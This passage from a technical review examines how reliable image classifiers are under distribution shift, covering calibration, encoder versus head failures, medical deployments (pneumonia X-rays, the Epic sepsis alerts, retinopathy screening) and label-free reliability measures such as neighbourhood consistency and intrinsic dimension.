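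A self-supervised encoder learns from unlabeled images, and a vision-language model learns from images with text. The calibration error combines two measures, so its values cannot be compared with ECE values from other studies.

In the first row, adversarial training raised robustness in matched models but lowered accuracy by eight points, which is consistent with the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proposed. Hesse and colleagues read the positive correlation between accuracy and adversarial robustness as evidence against that trade-off. Both results can hold because better architectures and more data can improve both qualities across the whole collection, while a developer with a fixed architecture and dataset still has to give up some of one to gain more of the other.

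Vision-language models kept all of their accuracy in new domains, such as sketches, but had by far the worst calibration. Their training data probably included images like these, though Hesse and colleagues found that the vision-language models also outperformed other models with similarly large training sets.

Hesse and colleagues also rank the models by a weighted average, after expressing each quality as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean so that qualities with different scales are comparable. The average can still hide a weakness. Hiera-B-Plus came second of 326 with a calibration error of 0.0130, while the widely used ResNet-50 came 214th with an error of 0.0021. Someone who mainly needed trustworthy confidence values might well prefer ResNet-50.

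### Calibration under shift

A model can lose accuracy in a new hospital without becoming badly calibrated if its confidence also drops, but Corso and colleagues found that calibration tended to get worse on shifted data. On iWildCam and FMoW, models that were well calibrated on familiar data tended to be better calibrated on shifted data, but on Camelyon17 there was no strong relation. Good calibration under one shift was a weaker predictor of calibration under another.

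They also tested temperature scaling, choosing the temperature on familiar data. It generally improved the calibration score, though less on Camelyon17. A temperature chosen this way can correct the overconfidence a model already has on familiar data, but not the overconfidence that the shift adds. For example, suppose a model always has a confidence of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time on familiar data and 65% on shifted data. Its calibration errors are 0.10 and 0.25. A temperature that lowers the confidence to 0.8 reduces them to zero and 0.15.

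The link between calibration and robustness to shift, the only one that Corso and colleagues found on all three tasks, may partly follow from how they define the scores. Suppose a model has accuracy $a$ on familiar data, keeps a share $\rho$ of it under each of the three shifts, and has a confidence of $a$ throughout. Its robustness score is $\rho$. Its calibration error is zero on familiar data and $a(1-\rho)$ on each shifted dataset, so the calibration score is

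$$1 - 2 \times \frac{0 + 3a(1-\rho)}{4} = 1 - 1.5\,a(1-\rho)$$

With $a = 0.8$, a fall in $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the calibration score from 0.88 to 0.64. A loss of accuracy thus also lowers a model's calibration score if its confidence does not change. This effect cannot fully explain the correlation, which Corso and colleagues trace mainly to their fine-tuned models.

### Separating the encoder from the head

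None of these comparisons shows whether the encoder or the head failed. A new head will solve the problem if the encoder still distinguishes the classes on shifted data and the old head uses the wrong features, but not if the encoder has lost the features needed to tell them apart.

Let $A(f)$ be the highest accuracy that any head could reach on the shifted data with the encoder $f$, and let $A_{\max}$ be the highest accuracy that anyone could reach from the photographs themselves. For a model with head $c$, the total shortfall is then

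$$A_{\max} - \mathrm{acc}(c \circ f) = \underbrace{A_{\max} - A(f)}_{\text{lost in the encoder}} + \underbrace{A(f) - \mathrm{acc}(c \circ f)}_{\text{lost in the head}}$$

In the original ruler example, a head that relies on the ruler gets 50% accuracy in the new clinic. The encoder keeps both the border and the ruler, so the whole shortfall comes from the head. If the encoder had kept only the ruler, accuracy would still be 50%, but the whole shortfall would come from the encoder.

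Teney and colleagues froze the encoders in their Camelyon17 experiment, so when a head that trained for longer did worse at the new hospital, the encoder could not be responsible for the change. The choice of encoder also mattered, because heads on different encoders had quite different accuracy at the new hospital despite similar accuracy on familiar data. All these heads learned only from familiar hospitals, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy a head trained with labels from the new hospital could have recovered.

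A developer can also retrain the head on data in which the shortcut does not work. This method is called deep feature reweighting, or last-layer retraining. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it as a baseline on datasets such as Waterbirds. It keeps the encoder and fits a new head to a small set of examples in which each combination of bird and background appears equally often, so the developer must know the background of each example as well as its label.

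Suppose an encoder reduces each photograph to two independent clues. The bird's shape indicates the right label 90% of the time. The background does so for 95% of the training photographs. When the clues conflict, the background is more likely to be right, because the odds of the shape's label against the background's label are $0.9 \times 0.05$ to $0.1 \times 0.95$, or about 1 to 2. The best head for the training data therefore follows the background. It is right about 95% of the training photographs but wrong about every waterbird on land.

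In a balanced set, the background carries no information about the label, so a new head trained on that set learns to predict the label from the shape. The table shows the result for this encoder and for one that has discarded the shape.

| Encoder and head | Familiar data | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps both clues, original head | 95% | 0% |
| Keeps both clues, head from balanced data | 90% | 90% |
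| Keeps only the background, original head | 95% | 0% |
| Keeps only the background, head from balanced data | About 50% | About 50% |

With their original heads, the two encoders have identical scores, including on the worst group. Their scores differ only after the heads are retrained. Real encoders usually fall between the two. In the successful case, retraining also lowers the score on familiar data by five points, so a developer who judged the new head by the usual test would reject it.

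If a new head succeeds on photographs it was not trained on, this shows that the encoder kept enough information. A perfect score on 500 training photographs would not show this, because a linear head on 512 numbers can usually fit any labels on up to 513 photographs. A new head can also fail when the encoder did keep enough information, either because the information is in a form that a linear head cannot use or because there are too few labels to find it.

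If the encoder has lost the feature, the developer has to change the encoder or add to it. Fine-tuning changes the encoder but does not always improve it. Corso and colleagues describe earlier work in which pretrained models were more accurate on shifted data than their accuracy on familiar data would predict, but lost that advantage as fine-tuning continued. Wortsman and colleagues countered this by averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. On ImageNet, ordinary fine-tuning gave 86.2% accuracy on familiar data and an average of 68.6% over five shifts, while the averaged model reached 87.1% and 77.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning had evidently damaged something that the original weights could restore, but averaging changes every layer, so the result does not show whether the damage was in the encoder or the head.

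Another option is to combine encoders that have learned different things. Joining the representations of two training runs into one longer vector can never reduce the accuracy of the best possible head, because a head can always ignore one half:

$$A\big((f_1, f_2)\big) \ge \max\big(A(f_1),\, A(f_2)\big)$$

If one training run preserved information about a lesion's border and the other about its colour, a head on the joined vector can use both. Corso and colleagues cite a case in which different training appears to have produced complementary models. Combining a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet and a vision-language model with 75.5% raised accuracy by 7%. That experiment combined the models' outputs instead of their representations, so some of the gain may come from averaging out errors. Joining two vectors of 512 numbers also doubles what the new head has to learn, which is a disadvantage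 for a hospital with only a few hundred confirmed diagnoses.

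## Observations of deployed systems

A classifier can do worse in a hospital than it did in development even if nothing is wrong with its encoder. Its inputs may change because clinics have different cameras or poorer light. The prevalence of a disease (the share of tested patients who have it) may differ from that in the training data. Labelling practice may also differ, so that the same patient counts as ill in one set of records and healthy in another. The workflow may not be what the developers expected, for example if nobody has time to act on the model's warnings.

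Medicine has detailed records of all four. Most of the studies report a model's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and within one hospital it stays the same if the disease becomes rarer and nothing else changes.

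### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained and tested image networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The test imitated a new hospital adopting one of the models, though no hospital used them on patients. The table shows each model's AUC on X-rays that were not in its training data.

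| Training data | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Mount Sinai only | NIH only | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

A developer who trained and tested a model on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH would have reported an AUC of 0.931, but the model's AUC at Indiana was 0.815. The pooled AUC was also far higher than the model's AUC at either Mount Sinai or NIH alone. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so a model can score well on the pooled data just by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, using no other information, gives an AUC of 0.861.

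We can roughly reproduce that figure. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test set came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. Ranking X-rays by hospital alone therefore puts a random case above a random non-case 73% of the time. Another 25% of pairs come from the same hospital and count as half, which brings the total to about 0.86.

A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

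To test whether the pneumonia models used this shortcut, Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in pneumonia prevalence. When both hospitals had a prevalence of 5%, the model's AUC was 0.739 on the pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC was 0.641. This is good evidence that the shortcut raised the pooled score. It is less certain that the shortcut also lowered performance in Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

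The first table also suggests a milder reading of the main result, which is that performance fell from 0.931 to 0.815 mostly because 0.931 was too high. The model trained on both hospitals did about as well in Indiana as within Mount Sinai, and apparently better than the models trained on one hospital.

Part of the difference in prevalence came from the patients. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Labelling also contributed, because Zech and colleagues' software marked a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used.

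A change in prevalence alone would be easy to repair. Suppose that X-rays with pneumonia look the same in two hospitals, and so do those without it. If $\pi$ is the prevalence in the first hospital, $\pi'$ the prevalence in the second, and $p$ a calibrated probability for the first, the right probability for the second is $p'$, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

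An X-ray with a 0.5 probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai would have a probability of about 0.02 at NIH. Correcting for this difference only requires adding a constant to the head's offset, so the encoder can stay as it is. Without the correction, the probabilities are badly wrong. When Zech and colleagues plotted the observed frequency of pneumonia against the predicted probability, the line for the Mount Sinai model at NIH had a slope of 0.047, compared with 1 for a calibrated model.

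### Sepsis warnings and the definition of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, released a model that scores every hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

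*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model's scores from 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, and only 843 of the flagged patients (about 12%) had it.

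In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed the labels. He explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals and services, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order can raise the score, and the model then gets credit for predicting what the doctor already suspected. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides defined sepsis differently.

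The two AUCs thus measure performance on different tasks, and nobody has established how much of the gap between them is due to the labels rather than to Michigan's patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external AUCs for this first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

The case is also weaker evidence about learned representations than its fame suggests, because the first version was a logistic regression with no encoder. It computed its score directly from recorded facts such as vital signs and orders.

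Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built from many small decision trees. It was meant to correct the earlier problems, and hospitals could tune it to their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it in live use through 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, similar to or better than the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The type of model, its inputs, the labels and the local tuning had all changed, so the study can't show which changes helped.

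Even when the AUC was good, most alerts could be wrong. For each health system, the table uses the score threshold that detects 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Score that detects 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
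| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but a larger share of its flagged patients were false alarms than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. At Oregon's prevalence, MetroHealth's figures would imply that about half of the flagged patients had sepsis. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have detected far fewer than 60% of its cases. The AUC would not have shown this, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

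Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, and the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases, so detecting 60% of the remaining cases means detecting about 42% of the total.

Results look even worse when counted by individual score instead of by patient. A nurse who responds to a single alert wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. For predicting sepsis within four hours, the AUC at Michigan was 0.75, and staff would have had to evaluate 69 alerts to find one case. Wong and colleagues call the alert burden a known limitation of all sepsis prediction models and recommend that hospitals silence repeated alerts. This reduces the number of alerts but does not make them more accurate.

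### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so many countries photograph the eyes of people with diabetes. Google developed a deep learning system that grades these photographs. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) validated the system on 25,326 images from Thailand, all clear enough to grade. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (2025) points out that many studies likewise test such systems on high-quality images and overlook missing or poor ones.

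Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were trying out a deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy in eye photographs (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system had identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy in development, but in the clinics it rejected more than a fifth of the images because their quality was too poor. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. The system also had to upload each image, and one nurse said that a slow connection had limited her clinic to 10 patients in two hours.

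None of these complaints concerns a wrong diagnosis. Declining to judge a blurred photograph is selective prediction, and it may well be the right decision for the model, but the burden falls on the clinic and its patients. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) describes how the researchers first changed the protocol rather than the network, so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images and the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

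Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. When the system gave a grade, it detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease and correctly cleared 95.4% of the patients without it. The retina specialists who checked the images as a safeguard detected 84.8% and cleared 95.5%.

Later results from India were similar. Clinics there had screened more than 600,000 patients with the system when Brant, Singh and colleagues published *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025). For the study, ophthalmologists graded a random sample of images from 4,537 patients, taken at 45 sites with three makes of camera. Among gradable images, the system detected 97.0% of severe cases and correctly classified 96.4% of the others as not severe. It graded the four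 severe cases it missed as moderate, which still warranted referral, so every patient with severe retinopathy in the sample was referred to a specialist.

These numbers are reassuring, with some reservations. The sample included only images on which all three graders agreed, which probably removed some of the hardest ones, and several authors work for Google. The system also rejected 947 of the 4,537 images (20.9%), while the ophthalmologists found only 596 impossible to grade, so it must have rejected at least 351 images that specialists could read. It rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. A screening programme that looked only at accuracy would miss that the system was much less useful for older people.

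### Why records rarely identify the faulty part

These cases show all four kinds of change, but few clear failures of a representation. Where even specialists could not read a rejected Indian image, the information was probably missing and no encoder could have recovered it. For the other 351 or more rejected images, the encoder may have lost something visible in the photograph, or the quality threshold may have been too strict. Brant and colleagues write that the threshold was deliberately strict and that each institution could adjust it. They could not measure what had made the images poor, because the clinics did not photograph the front of the eye, where a cataract would show.

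The pneumonia models come closest to a failure of the representation, but the evidence is incomplete. Their encoders evidently kept information about the hospital, and the trained models used it. Zech and colleagues did not freeze an encoder and retrain its head on balanced data, which would have helped to separate a failure of the representation from a failure of the head. The AUCs of 0.805 and 0.733 within single hospitals show that the encoders also kept some information about the lungs.

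Staff may not notice that the inputs differ. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards without error. When Zech and colleagues then inspected the images, they found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that one of them stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model trained only on this hospital's data could have learned the same kind of shortcut.

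A deployed model can also change the records later used to evaluate it. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as a sepsis case only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and the model flags 60 of them. If clinicians treat all 60 but only 20 of the 40 it missed, the records will contain 80 cases and the model will appear to have detected 75% of cases instead of 60%. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it limited in their study because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version was introduced, and because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

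Hospitals that buy a model usually see only its scores, and Epic's models are proprietary. Records of these scores can show that alerts are often wrong or that the model's performance has dropped. To locate the fault, investigators would also need the original inputs, access to the model's inner layers, and diagnoses that did not depend on the model's output.

### Better metrics and reliable systems

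If failures in use have so many causes, improving a model's scores on reliability tests may not make the whole system reliable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar argument based on Corso and colleagues' comparison of models, which it funded. The properties measured in that comparison seldom changed together, so CSET warns that improving them may do nothing for properties that nobody can measure in advance, such as performance in a real clinic.

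This argument is by analogy, and it depends on which models one compares, since Hesse and colleagues found the qualities more closely related in their larger collection. CSET also makes an exception for extensive pre-training, which improved the reliability metrics together. The medical cases support the warning for a different reason. Changes to training cannot fix a clinic's slow internet connection, and a model can score perfectly against billing codes that do not match the patients' illnesses.

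However, a metric can expose a failure even if it doesn't help fix it. A separate AUC for each hospital would have shown that the pneumonia model's 0.931 was inflated. The Thai clinics could have anticipated extra referrals from the share of images that the eye-screening system answers, and a hospital can use the share of a sepsis model's alerts that are right to estimate how many false alarms to expect. None of these problems is visible from accuracy alone. CSET would keep using metrics, but recommends that regulators decide which aspects of reliability matter for each use and test those, instead of looking for a single test that covers everything. On this evidence, a bad score is a much stronger reason to hold a model back than a set of good scores is to trust it.

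The EU's AI Act treats accuracy and robustness as separate requirements. Under Article 15, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems, which include some medical devices, must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy level and the metric used in the instructions for use. They don't have to declare a figure for robustness, but systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that robustness here covers unintentional causes and cybersecurity covers deliberate attacks. It criticises the article for leaving unclear what part accuracy should play in measuring robustness or cybersecurity, and notes that the duty applies to whole systems,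 while machine learning research mostly tests models. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

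## What a reliability measure would need to measure

If a hospital is going to hold a model back because of a bad score, the score should reflect a fault in the model. Some scores in the earlier experiments partly reflected other things, such as the scale of the representations or the number of bins. Ideally, a measure of reliability would meet five requirements:

1. It adds information beyond accuracy. Among models with the same accuracy, those with worse scores should fail more often or more badly.
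2. It ignores changes to the encoder and head that leave every prediction the same.
3. It gives no credit to an encoder that maps every input to the same vector.
4. It predicts failures under conditions that its designers did not use to develop it.
5. People can compute it with the labels they have.

Existing measures generally fail at least one of these, and some of the requirements conflict with each other.

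### Changes that a head can undo

Suppose blurring moves a photograph's representation by a distance of 5, or 25 when squared. If we multiply every representation by 0.1 and every head weight by 10, the head's scores stay the same, because $(10W)(0.1z) + b = Wz + b$, and so do all the predictions and confidence values. But the distance is now 0.5, and its square is 0.25. The mean squared movement over a test set also falls a hundredfold, so a developer could report a large gain in stability without changing any predictions. Yang's scores for stability and structural robustness have the same weakness, although they fall tenfold because they use unsquared distances.

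Scale is only one example. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$Wz + b = (WA^{-1})(Az) + b$$

so a developer can also rotate the representation space, or stretch it in one direction, and adjust the head to compensate. One repair is to compare the movement with the ordinary variation between photographs. If $\Delta z$ is the movement, $D$ the number of dimensions and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the representations, then $A$ cancels out of

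$$m = \frac{1}{2D}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta z^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta z\big]$$

A value of 0 means that blurring doesn't change the representations, and 1 means that blurring a photograph typically moves its representation as far as the distance between the representations of two random photographs. The drawback is that the measure weights every direction equally, including those the head ignores.

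Taken literally, the requirement to ignore all changes that preserve predictions is too strict. By the fiber criterion from the theory section, a measure that met it could be computed from the predictions alone, so it couldn't be used to tell whether a new head would do better. For example, appending the camera type to a representation changes no predictions, but it gives a new head a shortcut to learn. A more sensible requirement covers only reversible changes, such as multiplication by $A$, which neither add nor remove information.

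### Encoders that keep nothing useful

As earlier examples showed, an encoder that maps every photograph to the same vector is perfectly stable, and a classifier that ignores its input can be perfectly calibrated and get 0.8 on Corso and colleagues' averaged score. The corrected movement $m$ is undefined when the representations do not vary, so a constant encoder cannot score well on it. However, an encoder that records only which camera took the photograph would get a perfect $m$ of 0 under blur, and it may be just as useless for diagnosis.

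No label-free measure can rule out such encoders. Suppose one developer wants to identify the camera and another wants to diagnose the lesion, and both use this encoder on the same photographs. It is ideal for the first task and, if the camera has nothing to do with the diagnosis, useless for the second. A score that uses no labels must be the same for both tasks. Label-free measures can warn of some problems, but a good score can't establish that a representation is fit for a task. The experiments on excessive invariance are another reason for caution, since they show that a model can be too stable.

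### Reliability over all the best heads

Park and colleagues define the reliability of a representation by what the best heads could do with it. Take several encoders $f_1, \dots, f_M$ and a collection $\mathcal{T}$ of tasks, and let $c_{i,t}$ be the best possible head for encoder $i$ on task $t$. For an input $x$ with label $y_t$ on task $t$,

$$\mathrm{Reli}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \mathrm{Perf}_t\Big(\big\{c_{1,t}(f_1(x)), \dots, c_{M,t}(f_M(x))\big\},\; y_t\Big)$$

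Reversible changes to an encoder have no effect on this quantity, because the best head undoes them. Otherwise, what it measures depends on the choice of $\mathrm{Perf}$. Park and colleagues suggest three options: how little the predictions vary between encoders, how confident the average prediction is, and how close the average prediction is to the right answer, measured by the Brier score (the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth).

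Unlike the variance, the Brier score depends on the labels. If all the encoders record only which camera was used, the best heads for diagnosis will all give the same probabilities, say 50% for each of two classes. The variance between them is zero, the best possible value. Their Brier score is 0.5, while a head that gives the correct class 100% would score 0. So only the variance version rewards encoders that are useless for diagnosis.

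The Brier version comes close to what a hospital would want, but computing it requires labels for every task of interest. Park and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute that needs no labels. In supervised learning, people often estimate uncertainty by training several models and checking how much their predictions differ. One might try comparing the models' representations in the same way.

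Their counterexample, the rotation from the first section, shows why this fails. Suppose one encoder places a photograph at $(3, 0)$ and its best head has weights $(1, 0)$, giving a score of 3. A second encoder is the first one rotated by half a turn, so it places the photograph at $(-3, 0)$. Its best head has weights $(-1, 0)$ and also gives 3. If the second encoder had a better head, rotating that head back would improve on the first encoder's best head, which is impossible. The two representations of the photograph are 6 apart, but the predictions are the same.

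### Neighbourhood consistency

Although the two encoders place the photograph at different points, they place it next to the same other photographs. Park and colleagues use this to compare encoders. They choose a set of reference photographs, find the $k$ nearest to the test photograph according to each encoder, and measure how much these sets of neighbours overlap. If $N_i(x)$ is the set for encoder $i$, the overlap between two encoders is

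$$J_{ij}(x) = \frac{|N_i(x) \cap N_j(x)|}{|N_i(x) \cup N_j(x)|}$$

Neighbourhood consistency is the average overlap over all pairs of encoders. (Park and colleagues divide the total by $M^2$ instead of the number of pairs, which shrinks every score by the same factor and so doesn't change their order.) The following example uses three encoders, $k = 3$, and numbered reference photographs.

| Test photograph | Neighbours, encoder 1 | Neighbours, encoder 2 | Neighbours, encoder 3 | Average overlap |
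|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.67 |
| Q | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 0.07 |

For P, encoders 1 and 2 share two of the four photographs that appear in either set, so their overlap is 0.5. Encoders 2 and 3 also have an overlap of 0.5, and encoders 1 and 3 have an overlap of 1. For Q, only encoders 1 and 2 share a neighbour, and their overlap is 0.2.

Some reversible changes to a representation space affect neighbourhood consistency, and others do not. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the space leaves the neighbours the same, but stretching it along one axis may change them. Suppose the test photograph is at $(0, 0)$ and two reference photographs are at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, so the first is closer. If a developer multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and divides the corresponding head weight by 3, the predictions stay the same but the second photograph becomes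 the closer one.

The main theorem explains why shared neighbours matter. Suppose some reference photograph lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the test photograph in every encoder's space, and that no head magnifies distances by more than a factor $L$. If the predictions for the reference photograph have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across encoders, then

$$\text{standard deviation of the predictions for } x \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon + \sigma$$

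With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, the limit is 0.19. Each head must give the two photographs similar predictions because their representations are close together, and the heads' predictions for the reference photograph already agree. Rescaling the representations does not change the limit. For example, multiplying them by 0.1 divides $\varepsilon$ by 10 and multiplies $L$ by 10, so $L\varepsilon$ stays the same.

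This bound limits disagreement between encoders but not the errors they share. Encoders that all measure the average brightness of a photograph would produce identical neighbours and a perfect consistency score, even if brightness is useless for the diagnosis.

By another theorem, a photograph with no consistent neighbour must either be far from all reference photographs in every encoder's space, or get predictions that disagree by more than the reference photographs' predictions do. The theorem requires heads that neither bring distinct representations too close together nor push them too far apart. Park and colleagues mention linear heads as an example. But ordinary classification heads don't satisfy this condition on the whole space because they are not injective there, as the theory section noted.

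### Perturbing one model's parameters

Few developers have the compute to train ten encoders, so Park and colleagues also tried a version that needs only one trained encoder. They made copies of it, added random Gaussian noise to each copy's parameters, and calculated neighbourhood consistency across the copies.

The scores depend on the amount of noise. With very little, all copies have the same neighbours and every photograph gets the highest score. With too much, the neighbours are essentially random and every score is close to zero. Park and colleagues choose the noise level at which the scores differ most between training photographs, a method that needs no labels. In their tests, this level was close to the one at which the scores best predicted performance.

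A version of the main theorem covers the perturbed copies. It requires the test and reference photographs to be close on average across the copies, rather than in every copy. The average uses the fourth power of the distance, so large distances count heavily. The theorem still assumes the best head for each perturbed encoder, whereas a deployed model keeps its one head. The copies also inherit whatever features the original relied on, so if the original learned to use the ruler, small changes to its parameters are unlikely to expose the problem.

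### How well consistency predicts performance

Park and colleagues tested both versions on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 encoders trained with the self-supervised methods SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. They used 5,000 reference images and 100 neighbours. They trained a linear head for each pair of classes and averaged each image's results over the pairs that included its class.

The table shows how well four measures ranked images by their Brier scores. Kendall's $\tau$ is the chance that two random images are in the right order minus the chance that they are in the wrong order, so 0 is no better than guessing. Each range covers all encoders and datasets. For transfer, the encoders were trained on TinyImageNet and the heads used other datasets.

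| Measure | Same dataset | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood consistency, ten encoders | 0.17 to 0.37 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Distance to the nearest reference image | −0.16 to 0.34 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Length of the representation | 0.02 to 0.33 | −0.01 to 0.18 |
| Agreement between raw representations | −0.19 to 0.11 | −0.18 to 0.02 |

As the counterexample suggests, agreement between raw representations was a poor guide and usually pointed in the wrong direction. Neighbourhood consistency was the only one of the four measures that never did. For the reliability of single encoders, the version with perturbed parameters, which takes less compute, ranged from 0.12 to 0.32 and from 0.04 to 0.18.

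These correlations are still weak. A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that about 68% of pairs are in the right order, and the transfer results correspond to between 51% and 58%. Transfer is the closest thing here to a condition outside the design, and there the length of the representation did about as well. Neighbourhood consistency was also more closely related to the heads' confidence than to their Brier scores in all 30 settings with ten encoders. This fits the theorem, which concerns agreement rather than correctness.

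### Applying it to supervised encoders

The theorems don't depend on how the encoders were trained, so the bounds and the counterexample also apply to supervised encoders. The correlations may not hold for supervised encoders, because supervised training arranges representations differently.

Suppose the reference set has 500 photographs from each of ten classes, and supervised training has packed each class into such a tight cluster that the order within it is random. If a photograph is clearly a mole, every encoder finds its 100 nearest neighbours among the same 500 moles. Two random choices of 100 from 500 share about 20, so the overlap is about $20/180$, or 0.11, even though the encoders agree completely about the class. With $k = 500$, the overlap would be 1.

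In supervised learning, developers have labels for the reference photographs, so they could compare the neighbours' classes instead of their identities. Every encoder would then find 100 moles. This variant still needs testing, and mistakes in the labels would affect it. When Fan and Li trained networks on wrong labels, nearly all the mislabelled images ended up closer to the wrong class at the last layer, so encoders trained on the same wrong labels would probably find neighbours from the same wrong class.

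### Scoring whole models without labels

Other label-free measures give one score to a whole model, so a developer can choose an encoder from a public collection without labelling anything. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared seven such measures on 260 vision models and six main datasets. Intrinsic dimension was the most dependable overall.

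Intrinsic dimension estimates how many numbers it would take to describe the variation in a set of representations. A vector may have 512 coordinates, but if the representations all lie near a curved surface, two numbers are enough. The estimate uses the ratio $\mu_i$ between the distances from representation $i$ to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the typical ratio (the median) is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 for two dimensions and 1.04 for twenty. From $N$ representations, the estimate is

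$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}$$

Models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate when Arputharaj and colleagues fitted a new linear head. The table gives the rank correlations, with statistically insignificant ones in parentheses. Negative values mean the measure worked as intended.

| Dataset | All models | Supervised | Self-supervised | ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
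| CIFAR-100 (objects) | −0.60 | −0.56 | −0.69 | (−0.06) |
| ImageNet (objects) | −0.63 | −0.59 | −0.46 | −0.45 |
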